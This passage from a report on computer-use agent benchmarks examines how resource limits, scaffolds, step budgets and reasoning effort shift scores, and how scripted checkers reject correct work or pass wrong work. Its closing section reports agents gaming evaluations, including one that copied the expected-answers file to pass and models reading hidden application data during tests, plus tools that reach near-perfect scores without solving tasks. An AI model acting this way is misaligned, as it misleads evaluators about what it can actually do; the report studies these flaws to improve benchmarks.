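The difference came from how the two systems enforced limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded that amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's provider let tasks exceed it temporarily.

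Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit:

- Between the strict limit and three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. Success changed by no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway.
- Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4. Even if every rescued run had succeeded, more than half of this gain must have come from elsewhere.
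- Over the whole range, success rose by 6 points.

Anthropic attributes the extra gain to methods that only work with plenty of memory. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a strict limit, this uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. Memory limits can therefore favor one AI model over another.

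The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair problems. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with 10 attempts each. Anthropic also noticed, but didn't measure, that success varied with the time of day, probably because the service running the model slows down when busy.

The company advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. That is reasonable for coding tests, but the threshold for computer use could be higher or lower. It could be lower because office tasks rarely need as much memory as building large programs, or higher because a slow desktop also changes what the agent sees when it chooses its next action.

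Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set new limits and gave every task eight hours. It also introduced a useful rule for version numbers. If the maintainers change the agent's environment, including its memory, developers must run their agents again. If the maintainers change only a checker, developers just need to rescore the old runs.

Correcting a benchmark can change agents' scores a lot without changing their ranking much. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, including problems with instructions, checkers and environments. Repairs raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order.

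### Self-hosted copies or live sites?

Self-hosting websites solves many of these problems. *OSWorld 2.0* hosts its own web services for this reason, and because evaluators can't reproduce the histories that live sites keep. Self-hosting also lets evaluators introduce changes deliberately. In some OSWorld 2.0 tasks, a new email or chat message arrives while the agent is working, and the same message can arrive in every run.

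Copies of websites can be hard to set up. Kara and colleagues left out WebArena's map tasks because they couldn't set up the map site properly, and Andreux and colleagues had to repair it by hand. Copies also tend not to change over time. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that VisualWebArena resets reliably, but that its task variations only swap details within the same interface and data. The *TIMEWARP* results show that even a perfectly repeatable score on one site design may poorly predict performance on the next.

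Live sites test agents on current designs and real obstacles, but they can also invalidate a large share of tasks. *WebFovea* (2026) tested a web agent on 100 live-site tasks. The team couldn't reach the websites for 16 tasks, and for 13 the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition from the site. Across all runs, the agent answered about 55 tasks correctly at least once. If the two groups of faulty tasks don't overlap, excluding them leaves 71 tasks and raises the success rate from about 55% to about 77%.

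Evaluators handle blocked sites in different ways. Andreux and colleagues used rotating proxies on WebVoyager and moved tasks from Google to Bing. Akkil and colleagues could not determine how testers handled CAPTCHAs when scoring Skyvern, Google's Project Mariner or OpenAI's Operator, or where the tests took place. They consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs alone.

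*Back to Basics* (2026) removed from Online-Mind2Web the nine sites where at least half of the runs, over two full tests, ended with the agent reporting a block. The rule doesn't depend on whether the agent solved the tasks, so developers can't use it to drop tasks just because they are hard. The remaining tasks still form a different test, and the researchers warn against comparing scores on them with scores on the full set.

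Restarting after a fault needs a similar rule. *Fara-7B* (2025), a report on a small computer-use model, averaged three full runs and restarted a test with a fresh browser when a connection dropped or a page took too long to load. Restarting is fair if the website caused the fault. If the agent caused it, for example by opening too many tabs, a restart gives that agent a second chance that others may not get. *OpenWebRL* (2026) records why each run ended, such as a finished task, too many steps or a crashed browser, so evaluators can tell outages from agent errors instead of scoring both as zero.

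Task writers can slow the drift in scores but not stop it. *CAP* (2026) has 420 tasks on 108 live websites. Its developers used relative dates and accepted ranges or several possible answers. They also tested agents about a week after preparing the tasks, but they still expect scores to drift.

Self-hosted sites are better for comparing agents or tracking progress, especially if they come in several versions and include some controlled failures. A claim that an agent can use today's web needs a live test as well. The evaluator should run all the agents in that test over the same days and from the same network, because an older score from another team may have been measured on different versions of the sites.

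## How much of the score comes from the scaffold and the budget?

In July 2025, OpenAI's model o3 completed 23.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks in a plain scaffold and 56.0% in a more elaborate one called Agent S2.5, according to Yutori's copy of the official results. Both agents had up to 100 steps per task. The 33-point difference comes from the scaffold, often called a harness, so each score measures the combination of o3 and its scaffold.

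Part of the gain from a scaffold can come from a second model. Xie and colleagues describe "agentic frameworks", in which a general model often plans each action and a specialized one finds the right place on the screen. GPT-4o completed about 5% of tasks alone and 29.3% with Jedi-7B, a small model that locates buttons and fields.

Newer models already handle a screen well and have less to gain from a scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% in a scaffold called Pointer Agent, which also lets it run code. Scores still depend on the choice of scaffold, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 66.0%, 67.1%, 74.5% and 76.3% in four scaffolds, all with 100 steps and one attempt per task.

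### What the agent sees and what it may do

An agent that receives only screenshots has to find each button in an image. An accessibility tree removes that step, and text input can help a weak model a lot. On the redesigned websites described earlier, a small Qwen model scored 3 to 25 points higher with a page's HTML than with labeled screenshots.

Scaffolds also differ in how many past screenshots they keep. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 256 phone tasks. The model completed 17.6% of them with up to four screenshots and 14.6% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

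Permission to run code changes the task more, because it lets an agent bypass the screen. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file and API operations, compared with about 37% for Claude Opus 4.7. Banning code would probably lower GPT-5.5's score more than Opus 4.7's.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that gives a model three roles. A manager chooses the next subtask, an executor carries it out through the screen or the command line, and an auditor inspects the result before the manager records it as done. With this scaffold, Qwen 3.7-Plus went from 2.8% (3 of 108 tasks) to 8.3% (9 tasks) on OSWorld 2.0. The three roles may not explain the whole gain, because the baseline was XLANG Lab's published result with one action per step, and the new scaffold also added direct command-line access and used 3.6 times as many output tokens.

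### Step limits

In 2025, o3's score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 9.1% to 23.0% as its step limit grew. Other models gained anywhere from less than 1 point to 20 points:

| Success rate by step limit | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 9.7% | not listed | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

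When limited to 15 steps, o3 ranked just below Kimi-VL-A3B, a much weaker model according to the 100-step results. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell slightly when the limit rose above 50 steps, but the drop is probably noise, since each figure comes from a single full run.

OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks, so it tested limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. The table gives the share of tasks each agent fully completed, from the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard hosted by Snorkel AI, a project partner. The last column shows the average number of steps each agent used under the 500-step limit.

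| Agent | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps | Average steps used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, batched actions | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | 4.6% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 318 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single actions | 4.6% | 6.5% | 8.3% | 253 |
| MiniMax M3, single actions | 1.9% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 327 |
| Kimi K2.6, single actions | 1.9% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 179 |

GPT-5.5 usually finished well before 150 steps, so a higher limit made no difference. Opus 4.7 needed more than 300 steps on average. With a 150-step limit, GPT-5.5 completed almost three times as many tasks as Opus 4.7, but with a 500-step limit, Opus 4.7 was ahead by one task.

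These agents also did different amounts of work per step. With batched actions, a model can send several clicks and keystrokes before it sees the next screenshot. GPT-5.5 always used batched actions. When Claude Opus 4.8 used them, it made 482 tool calls in 103 steps, so a 500-step limit allowed it far more actions than it would allow an agent limited to one per step.

Batching raised the completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2% for Opus 4.7 and from 18.5% to 20.6% for Opus 4.8. Those gains are about five tasks and two tasks, and either could be due to chance. Batching can also hurt, because an agent that sends five clicks at once can't react if a pop-up appears after the first.

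The step budget can change which of two agents ranks higher, even when both batch their actions. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reports partial scores, which give credit for the checkpoints an agent met. GPT-5.5 leads Yutori's own Navigator n2 by 46.7% to 45.5% at 150 steps, but Navigator n2 leads by 62.0% to 49.5% at 300 steps.

### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they act. The Snorkel leaderboard has two entries for Claude Opus 5 at each level, all with batched actions and a 500-step limit:

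| Reasoning effort | Higher entry | Lower entry |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| Medium | 33.0% | 25.3% |
| High | 36.9% | 29.0% |
| Extra high | 33.3% | 30.2% |
| Maximum | 44.3% | 31.4% |

More reasoning generally raised scores, and the gap between low and maximum effort is at least 9 points whichever entries are compared. But the two entries at maximum effort differ by 12.9 points, even though the leaderboard shows the same settings for both. The leaderboard doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a changed scaffold, a different release of the tasks or ordinary variation between runs.

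More reasoning doesn't always raise the completion rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 9.3% of the tasks at medium effort, for about $14 per task, and 8.3% at maximum effort, for about $22. However, its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%.

Zhou and colleagues compared reasoning effort levels on desktop, browser and phone benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol improved on all three platforms when they went from no reasoning to medium effort, but gained little from higher effort. They also took longer over each task because they checked their work before stopping. In contrast, reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's phone score by 15 points but lowered its desktop score by 6.3, and its desktop runs became 53% shorter. A benchmark that turns reasoning on for every model therefore raises some models' scores and lowers others'.

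### Retries and the best of several attempts

A scaffold can make the agent try again after an error message, as a person would. But an agent that retries because the checker reported a failure is using information it wouldn't have in real use. The retry experiment described earlier gave agents this information, so its results aren't comparable with ordinary scores.

Agent S3, a successor to Agent S2.5, can instead make ten separate attempts and have a model compare them and choose one. With GPT-5, it scored 62.6% on single attempts, averaged over ten full runs, and 69.9% when choosing from ten attempts. This differs from pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes, because Agent S3 has to choose without knowing which attempts passed. The extra 7.3 points are a real improvement that a customer could also get by using roughly ten times as much computing.

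### An experiment with 432 configurations

Most of these comparisons change one setting at a time, and some change several at once by accident. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied five settings in every combination. They tested a coding agent on four tasks from astrophysics and genomics, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, so the results apply to computer use only by analogy. In each task, the agent had access to a published AI model made for that kind of problem and had to work out whether and how to use it.

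The researchers varied:

- the information given to the agent, from nothing extra to a full recipe (four levels)
- whether the agent reasoned, and whether it kept its reasoning for later steps (three levels)
- how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer (four levels)
- the time limit, at 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- the underlying model, in three sizes of Qwen3.5.

That makes 432 configurations. With five runs of each on all four tasks, the main experiment had 8,640 runs.

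In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished the task in some runs but not in others. The share ranged from 18% on multiple-choice astronomy questions to 72% on predicting how RNA folds. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%. Averaging five runs raises the share due to configurations to about 81% (0.461 / (0.461 + 0.539/5)). Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs.

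They measured each setting's effect as the gap between its best and worst levels, divided by the typical spread between repeated runs. They did not split the 46.1% among the five settings. They left out the astronomy questions, where the specialist model is worse than the agent's own model.

| Effect on the score | Promoter prediction | Redshift estimation | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
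| Model size | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Request to check | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information had the largest effect on every task, partly because a full recipe makes the task itself easier. The three models also come from one family, and the choice of model would probably have had a larger effect with a wider range of models. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect and information the second largest.

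The effect of extra time also depended on the model. With more time, all three Qwen models finished more often, but only the largest scored higher. The two smaller ones scored lower, perhaps because they used the time to continue with a bad approach. An evaluator who tested the time limit on one model could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about another.

### Does the scaffold matter as much as the model?

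Studies of coding agents disagree about how much the scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and attributed 32% of the variance in results to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold.

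The scaffold's 0.3% is a share of all the variation between individual passes and failures, most of which has nothing to do with the agent's average score, so even a small share can matter. For a pass-or-fail score, it means that scaffolds typically differ from their average by up to 2.7 points. The model's 2.7% means a typical difference of up to 8.2 points. The model therefore mattered about three times as much in that study, but the scaffold could still change the order of two entries with close scores. Kimi K3 also used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

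*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that researchers often compare scaffolds using one run of each, so they can't tell a better scaffold from a lucky run. In its own tests, which ran every model more than once, no scaffold led consistently on the hard tasks.

### What the leaderboard discloses

The official OSWorld-Verified table gives each entry's developer and the details below. These three entries show why the details matter:

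| | Claude Opus 5 | Pointer Agent with Opus 4.7 | Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 83.4% | 83.6% | 72.6% |
| Approach | General model | Agentic framework | Agentic framework |
| Maximum steps | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accessibility tree | No | No | No |
| Code actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several attempts per task | No | No | Yes |
| Full runs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
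| Date | August 2026 | May 2026 | December 2025 |

Opus 4.7's slightly higher success rate doesn't show that it is better than Opus 5, because Opus 4.7 had a more elaborate scaffold and could run code. The standard deviation of 0.0 is also misleading, because it comes from a single run. The top entry in the table, Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%, is listed without its underlying model.

The table has no columns for reasoning effort, cost, batched actions, task version or whether the agent attempted 361 or 369 tasks. Some of this may be in the agent's code, which developers must let XLANG Lab publish if they want the lab to verify a result. Trusted institutions can send their records instead.

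Two entries can be used to compare models only if they share the same task version, step limit, definition of a step, permitted inputs and actions, number of attempts, and scaffold. Their reasoning effort or cost must also be similar. The entries for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62.9%) and Kimi K2.5 (63.3%) nearly meet these conditions. All their listed settings match, but they were tested three months apart, and the table doesn't give their reasoning effort.

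### One standard scaffold, or the best one for each model?

The argument for a standard scaffold is that only a shared scaffold isolates the model's effect on the score. If each developer uses its own, the one with the most engineers or the largest computing budget has an advantage. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found that the coding scores companies report with their own scaffolds are typically 2–4% above the best open-source results.

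The objection is that no scaffold is neutral. WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix screen and command-line work, tested two models in several scaffolds, and Ma and colleagues reproduce the official results:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw (open source) | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent (open source) | 28.1% | 31.6% |

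On WeaveBench, each model scored highest in its own maker's scaffold and lost more than half of that score in the other company's. Using either company's scaffold as the standard would have given that company's model a lead of more than 20 points. In the open-source scaffolds, the models scored within 4 points of each other, and which one led depended on the scaffold.

As a compromise, *CUA-Lite* runs every model in the same environments but gives each its own adapter, which translates the shared actions into the model's own format. The choices in each adapter still affect the score, but Zhou and colleagues publish the settings so that others can run the same test.

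Testing each model in its best scaffold is the better way to choose a product, provided that the agents have the same budget in dollars or time. A step limit is a poor substitute because agents do very different amounts of work per step. A claim that one model is better than another needs results from more than one scaffold, and it is much more convincing if the model also scores higher in a scaffold that its maker didn't design.

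## How often do scripted checkers reject correct work?

Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 recorded failures and found that checkers had rejected correct work in 16 of them (10.7%). The reason depends on what the checker compares.

### What checkers compare

WebArena uses three kinds of check, which *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later web benchmark, reuses and describes:

- String matching compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. The strictest version requires identical text, a looser one requires the reference to appear somewhere in the answer, and a third asks a language model whether the two mean the same.
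- URL matching compares the address of the agent's final page with the expected address.
- Page-element matching reads particular parts of a page after the run, such as a text box, and compares them with the expected content.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found scripted checks that rejected correct answers while testing a web agent for *AgentOccam*. One string check required "1.7km", so "1.7 km" failed. Another required a bare phone number and rejected a full sentence containing it. The online shop's headphones page had two addresses with identical content, but the URL check accepted only one.

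The page-element checks had subtler problems. In one task, the agent had to draft a message to the shop owner through the contact form, but the instructions didn't specify whether to send it. The checker read the form's text box, which was empty after the message was sent, so an agent that sent it failed. Another checker looked for a forum post containing "is car necessary in NYC", so an agent that corrected the user's grammar failed.

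In five map tasks, the checker rejects even the reference answer. That answer consists of a driving time and a walking time, stored as separate items. A language model compares the agent's whole answer with each item in turn. An answer that gives both times does not fully match either one, so it scores 0.

Yang and colleagues list 82 of WebArena's 812 tasks for correction, about 10%. That share isn't the rate of false fails, because some corrections fix typos or wrong reference answers, and a faulty checker only matters when an agent does the task in a way the checker doesn't cover.

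OSWorld's checkers inspect files, settings and open web pages, and they can require details that the user never mentioned. In a car-rental task from Epoch AI's review, the checker requires a noon pickup, which the user didn't ask for. An agent that chooses the right dates and sorts the cars by number of seats, as the user asked, scores 0 if it leaves the pickup time at 10 a.m.

Other OSWorld checkers accepted only one of several correct results. XLANG Lab found a task that requires double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. Selecting both paragraphs together also changes the empty line between them, while selecting them one at a time doesn't, but either method does what the user asked. Another task requires joining two CSV files but doesn't specify what to do with the second header row. Some checkers also rejected spreadsheet formulas that gave the right result but differed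 from the reference formula.

WorkArena's checkers read database records. They could reject a valid result if, for example, the instruction left the wording of a description open but the checker required specific wording. This probably happens less often than on the open web, because many fields in an office database accept only a date, a number or a choice from a list.

### The audit of 150 failures

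Dong and colleagues used public recordings of each agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots at every step. The OSWorld recordings came from three agents, and those for the four web benchmarks came from AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of web-agent runs. The researchers drew 158 runs, spread across agents and, for OSWorld, across applications, and set eight aside to calibrate the labeling. The benchmarks had scored all of these runs as failures, so the audit can find false fails but not false passes.

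Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labeled each run as a genuine failure, a false fail, a broken task or unclear. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. These were all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or its cause, and 30 on which they agreed. If the two groups agreed, their label stood. Otherwise, a majority vote decided. The other 46 runs kept the label that both models had chosen.

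Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were judged wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). False fails accounted for 10.7 percentage points and broken tasks for 4.7. The labels involved judgment, and on the 104 shared runs the share of verdicts labeled wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the annotator. The models found far fewer false fails when they had no screenshots.

The table shows the results by benchmark. The intervals in the last column use the Wilson method, which the audit also used for its overall figures.

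| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | False fails as a share of failures (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 14.0% (7.3% to 25.3%) |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% (9.7% to 41.9%) |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% (4.5% to 32.1%) |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% (0% to 13.8%) |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0% (0% to 14.3%) |
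| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 10.7% (6.7% to 16.6%) |

All five WebArena errors came from string matching. In one, the agent correctly listed the five of the top ten posts in a books forum that recommended a single book, but the checker marked the answer wrong. On OSWorld, the checkers rejected valid solutions that their authors hadn't expected.

The percentages are rough because each benchmark had so few runs. WorkArena had no false fails in 24 runs, but its true rate could still be more than one in eight. The difference between WebArena and WorkArena is probably real, since a gap that large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time if their checkers were equally reliable (Fisher's exact test). The sample is too small to show whether OSWorld's checkers are better or worse than either. The overall 10.7% also depends on which benchmarks the researchers chose, and would probably have been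 lower with more WorkArena runs.

### Reviews of whole sets of runs

In AgentRewardBench, rule-based scoring missed 44.1% of the successes that human experts identified.

This figure can be consistent with the 10.7% because the two have different denominators. Suppose an agent completes 20 tasks out of 100 and the checker recognizes 11 of them. It missed 45% of the successes, but those nine tasks are 10% of the 89 recorded failures. When an agent is weak, a checker that misses many successes can still have a small share of false fails among its recorded failures. The two studies also overlap, since 93 of the 150 audited runs came from AgentRewardBench.

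Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed every failure, rather than a sample, on a selection of 165 WebArena tasks called WebArena-Lite. They ran GPT-5.5 once per task in each of four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without a written guide to the procedure. In all four, the scaffold kept a running summary of the agent's progress.

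Reviewers changed a failure to a success only when the evidence showed that the agent had finished the task. They relied first on the state of the website, then on screenshots, the results of each action and the final answer. They accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra words, and items in any order if the user hadn't specified one. They didn't accept half-completed forms or the agent's claim that it had succeeded. In one run, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report but never ran the report, so reviewers still counted it as a failure.

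| GPT-5.5 setting | Checker's score | Corrected score | False fails among recorded failures | Successes the checker missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 29.7% | 35.2% | 9 of 116 (7.8%) | 15.5% |
| 15 steps, guide | 29.7% | 37.0% | 12 of 116 (10.3%) | 19.7% |
| 25 steps | 26.1% | 34.5% | 14 of 122 (11.5%) | 24.6% |
| 25 steps, guide | 30.9% | 38.2% | 12 of 114 (10.5%) | 19.0% |

Across the four settings, reviewers found 47 false fails among 468 recorded failures, or 10.0%. This is lower than the 21.7% in the smaller WebArena sample, but within that sample's wide interval. The checker marked about one in five successes as failures.

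The errors also changed the comparisons between settings. When the step limit was raised from 15 to 25 without the guide, GPT-5.5's score fell by six tasks under the checker but by only one after the corrections. At 15 steps, the guide made no difference to the checker's score but raised the corrected score by three tasks. With one run per setting, differences this small could be chance, but the first comparison shows that false fails alone can account for most of an apparent decline.

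Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. A second reviewer looked at the cases the first had flagged as ambiguous, so most of the corrections depend on one person's judgment.

### Repairing the checkers

Two benchmark teams have tried to reduce false fails by rewriting their checkers. El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025), in *WebArena Verified*, audited all 812 WebArena tasks and made three main changes to the scoring:

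- The new checkers compare values by type, after converting them to a standard form. "Dec 15th" and "December 15th", for example, can then count as the same date.
- For tasks that change a website, they verify the site's underlying state instead of relying on how a page looks.
- The agent gives its answer in a fixed structure, with separate fields for the type of task, its status and any data it retrieved. An extra sentence around a phone number then can't cause a mismatch, although an agent that gets the structure wrong could fail despite having the right number.

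False fails fell by about 11% on the one agent tested. The paper's abstract doesn't specify whether this is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If it is relative, about 89 of every 100 false fails remained.

The released software, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), no longer uses substring matching or a language model for scoring. Every task has one check of the structured answer. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation* page, tasks that involve navigating or changing a site usually also have checks of network traffic, which cover the browser's requests and the site's responses. ServiceNow's *Network Event Based Evaluation* page says that a redesigned page doesn't break these network checks and that evaluators can rescore old runs without restarting the websites.

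Checking network traffic can also create false fails, because it examines how the agent did the task as well as the result. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that writes a program to call a website's API instead of clicking through its pages. Baya can publish exactly the forum post the user requested, but the network check would score the run as a failure because it looks for the request a browser sends when someone submits the form.

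Baya's developers therefore went back to checking the answer and the final state of the site. For tasks that WebArena scored by URL, they asked the agent for information found only on the target page. In their comparison, they credited browser-based agents for passing either these checks or the network check, so that no agent would fail because of its method. They also excluded 42 of 623 single-site tasks as ambiguous or impossible, despite using the revised instructions from WebArena Verified.

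XLANG Lab added more reference answers to some OSWorld tasks and gave full marks for matching any of them. Its revised checkers ignore dollar signs in currency cells, accept a range of shades for a color, and convert between units such as centimeters and pixels. They compare images in PDFs by overall similarity and ignore tiny visual differences. The e-book checker now averages several partial scores instead of multiplying them, which had meant that a single 0 made the whole score 0.

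These repairs didn't eliminate false fails. Dong and colleagues took their OSWorld runs from the repaired version, and 8 of the 57 failures were false fails. Loosening the checkers further would correct some of these errors, but each new tolerance also makes it easier for wrong work to pass.

### Correcting a reported score

If a review shows what share of an agent's failures are false fails, correcting its score is simple. Let s be the reported success rate and f the share of recorded failures that are false fails. Then

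corrected success rate = s + f(1 − s).

Suppose an agent scores 60% on OSWorld and 14% of its failures are false fails, as in the audit. Its corrected score is 0.60 + 0.14 × 0.40, or about 65.6%. The 14% is quite uncertain because it comes from only 57 failures. Its interval runs from 7.3% to 25.3%, which would put the corrected score between 62.9% and 70.1%.

This calculation assumes that every recorded pass is correct. If a share g of the passes are false passes, the formula becomes

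corrected success rate = s(1 − g) + f(1 − s).

In the example, if about 9.3% of the passes were wrong, the two kinds of error would cancel out and the reported 60% would be right. The audit didn't cover any passes, so it gives no value for g.

Nor does the 14% apply to a much stronger agent. It is a share of failures and, as with broken tasks, that share grows as genuine failures become rarer. The table shows two agents on a 100-task benchmark whose checker rejects 10% of correct work and never passes incorrect work:

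| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 50 | 90 |
| Recorded passes | 45 | 81 |
| Genuine failures | 50 | 10 |
| False fails | 5 | 9 |
| False fails as a share of failures | 9% | 47% |

For the weaker agent, 9% of the runs marked as failures were actually correct. An evaluator who applied that rate to the stronger agent's failures would raise its score from 81% to only 82.7%, although it had really completed 90% of the tasks.

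The share of successes that a checker misses also varies, so using it instead of the share of failures doesn't solve this. If OSWorld's checkers recognized only 55.9% of successes, as in AgentRewardBench, an agent that scored 60% would have completed an impossible 107% of the tasks (0.60 / 0.559). The miss rate may fall for newer agents if they have learned which formats and methods checkers accept, or if the benchmark's maintainers have repaired more checkers. It may rise if the agents find more unusual solutions. If all its passes were genuine, the system that scored 90.2% on OSWorld lost at most 9.8% of its correct work to the checkers.

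For a strong agent, it is better to review that agent's own failures. An agent that scores 83.5% on OSWorld has only about 60 failures, roughly as many as the audit covered for that benchmark, so a small team could read them all. Gan and colleagues recommend publishing the original score, the corrected score and the rules for making corrections.

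## How often do checkers pass work that is wrong?

The audits by Dong and colleagues and by Gan and colleagues covered only recorded failures, so they did not measure how many recorded passes were wrong.

In everyday work, too, false passes are harder to notice than false fails. When an agent fails a task it should be able to do, its developer has a reason to open the record and may find that the checker was at fault, but a success gives no such reason. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents, lists 28 checker defects found while the researchers built their tests, of which 24 rejected correct work and only 2 accepted wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers first blamed the model. False passes may have been rare in that study, but finding defects by investigating failures would also produce a similar ratio.

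Developers usually test a new checker by running it on the reference answer and confirming that it returns a pass. This test can't show whether the checker passes wrong work, because a checker that passes everything would also pass this test.

### Why wrong work passes

Some checks test too little, such as the one for OSWorld's zoom task, which accepts any lower zoom level. Zhu and colleagues found another in WebArena, where a user asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the language model that compares such answers accepted it. OSWorld's checkers also cover only the files and settings that a task concerns, so an agent that finishes the task but damages something else still passes.

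Other checkers give credit for doing nothing. τ-bench tests customer-service agents that handle requests to an airline or a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the agent should refuse, for example when a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket. The checker confirms that the booking database hasn't changed, so an agent that never does anything passes all of these tasks. It scores 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, which scores 35%.

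Sometimes an agent can find the reference answer. Epoch AI says a model could find OSWorld's target files online, though it knew of no case. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a case from their own tasks at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. An agent that had to write two financial risk reports opened the file of expected answers, copied the text and passed. In tests on *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 read hidden browser data or application databases, which don't necessarily contain the answer, in 16 of 108 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14.

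These weaknesses are widespread. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, an automated auditor that found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues turned such problems into a set of yes-or-no items, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its three parts cover task validity, outcome validity and reporting. One item requires that an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer, and another requires the developers to publish the score of a trivial agent.

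The researchers collected 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers used or that had won awards, and assessed ten that had open code. They rated each benchmark by the share of applicable items it met, then ran experiments to see how much the flaws they had found could change an agent's score.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The largest effects were:

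| Benchmark | Requirement it failed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Trivial answers or changes must not pass | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Listing every possible answer must not pass | An agent that outputs all the data scores 40% |
| WebArena | Same as above, and developers must test any model judge | Scores are 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | Agents must have no access to the reference tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
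| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | Test inputs must cover unusual cases | Scores are about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | The environment must not change after release | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

Unlike the others, OSWorld errs by failing correct work. Website changes had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks, and XLANG Lab set out to repair faults of this kind that same month.

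The figures in the last column don't all measure the same thing. The 38%, 40% and 100% are what a sham agent could score, not how much false passes raised any real agent's score. An agent that looks up the ticket and correctly refuses to change it also passes, as it should. The KernelBench figure comes closer to measuring the real effect of false passes, because the researchers reran existing solutions on additional tests and counted how many no longer passed.

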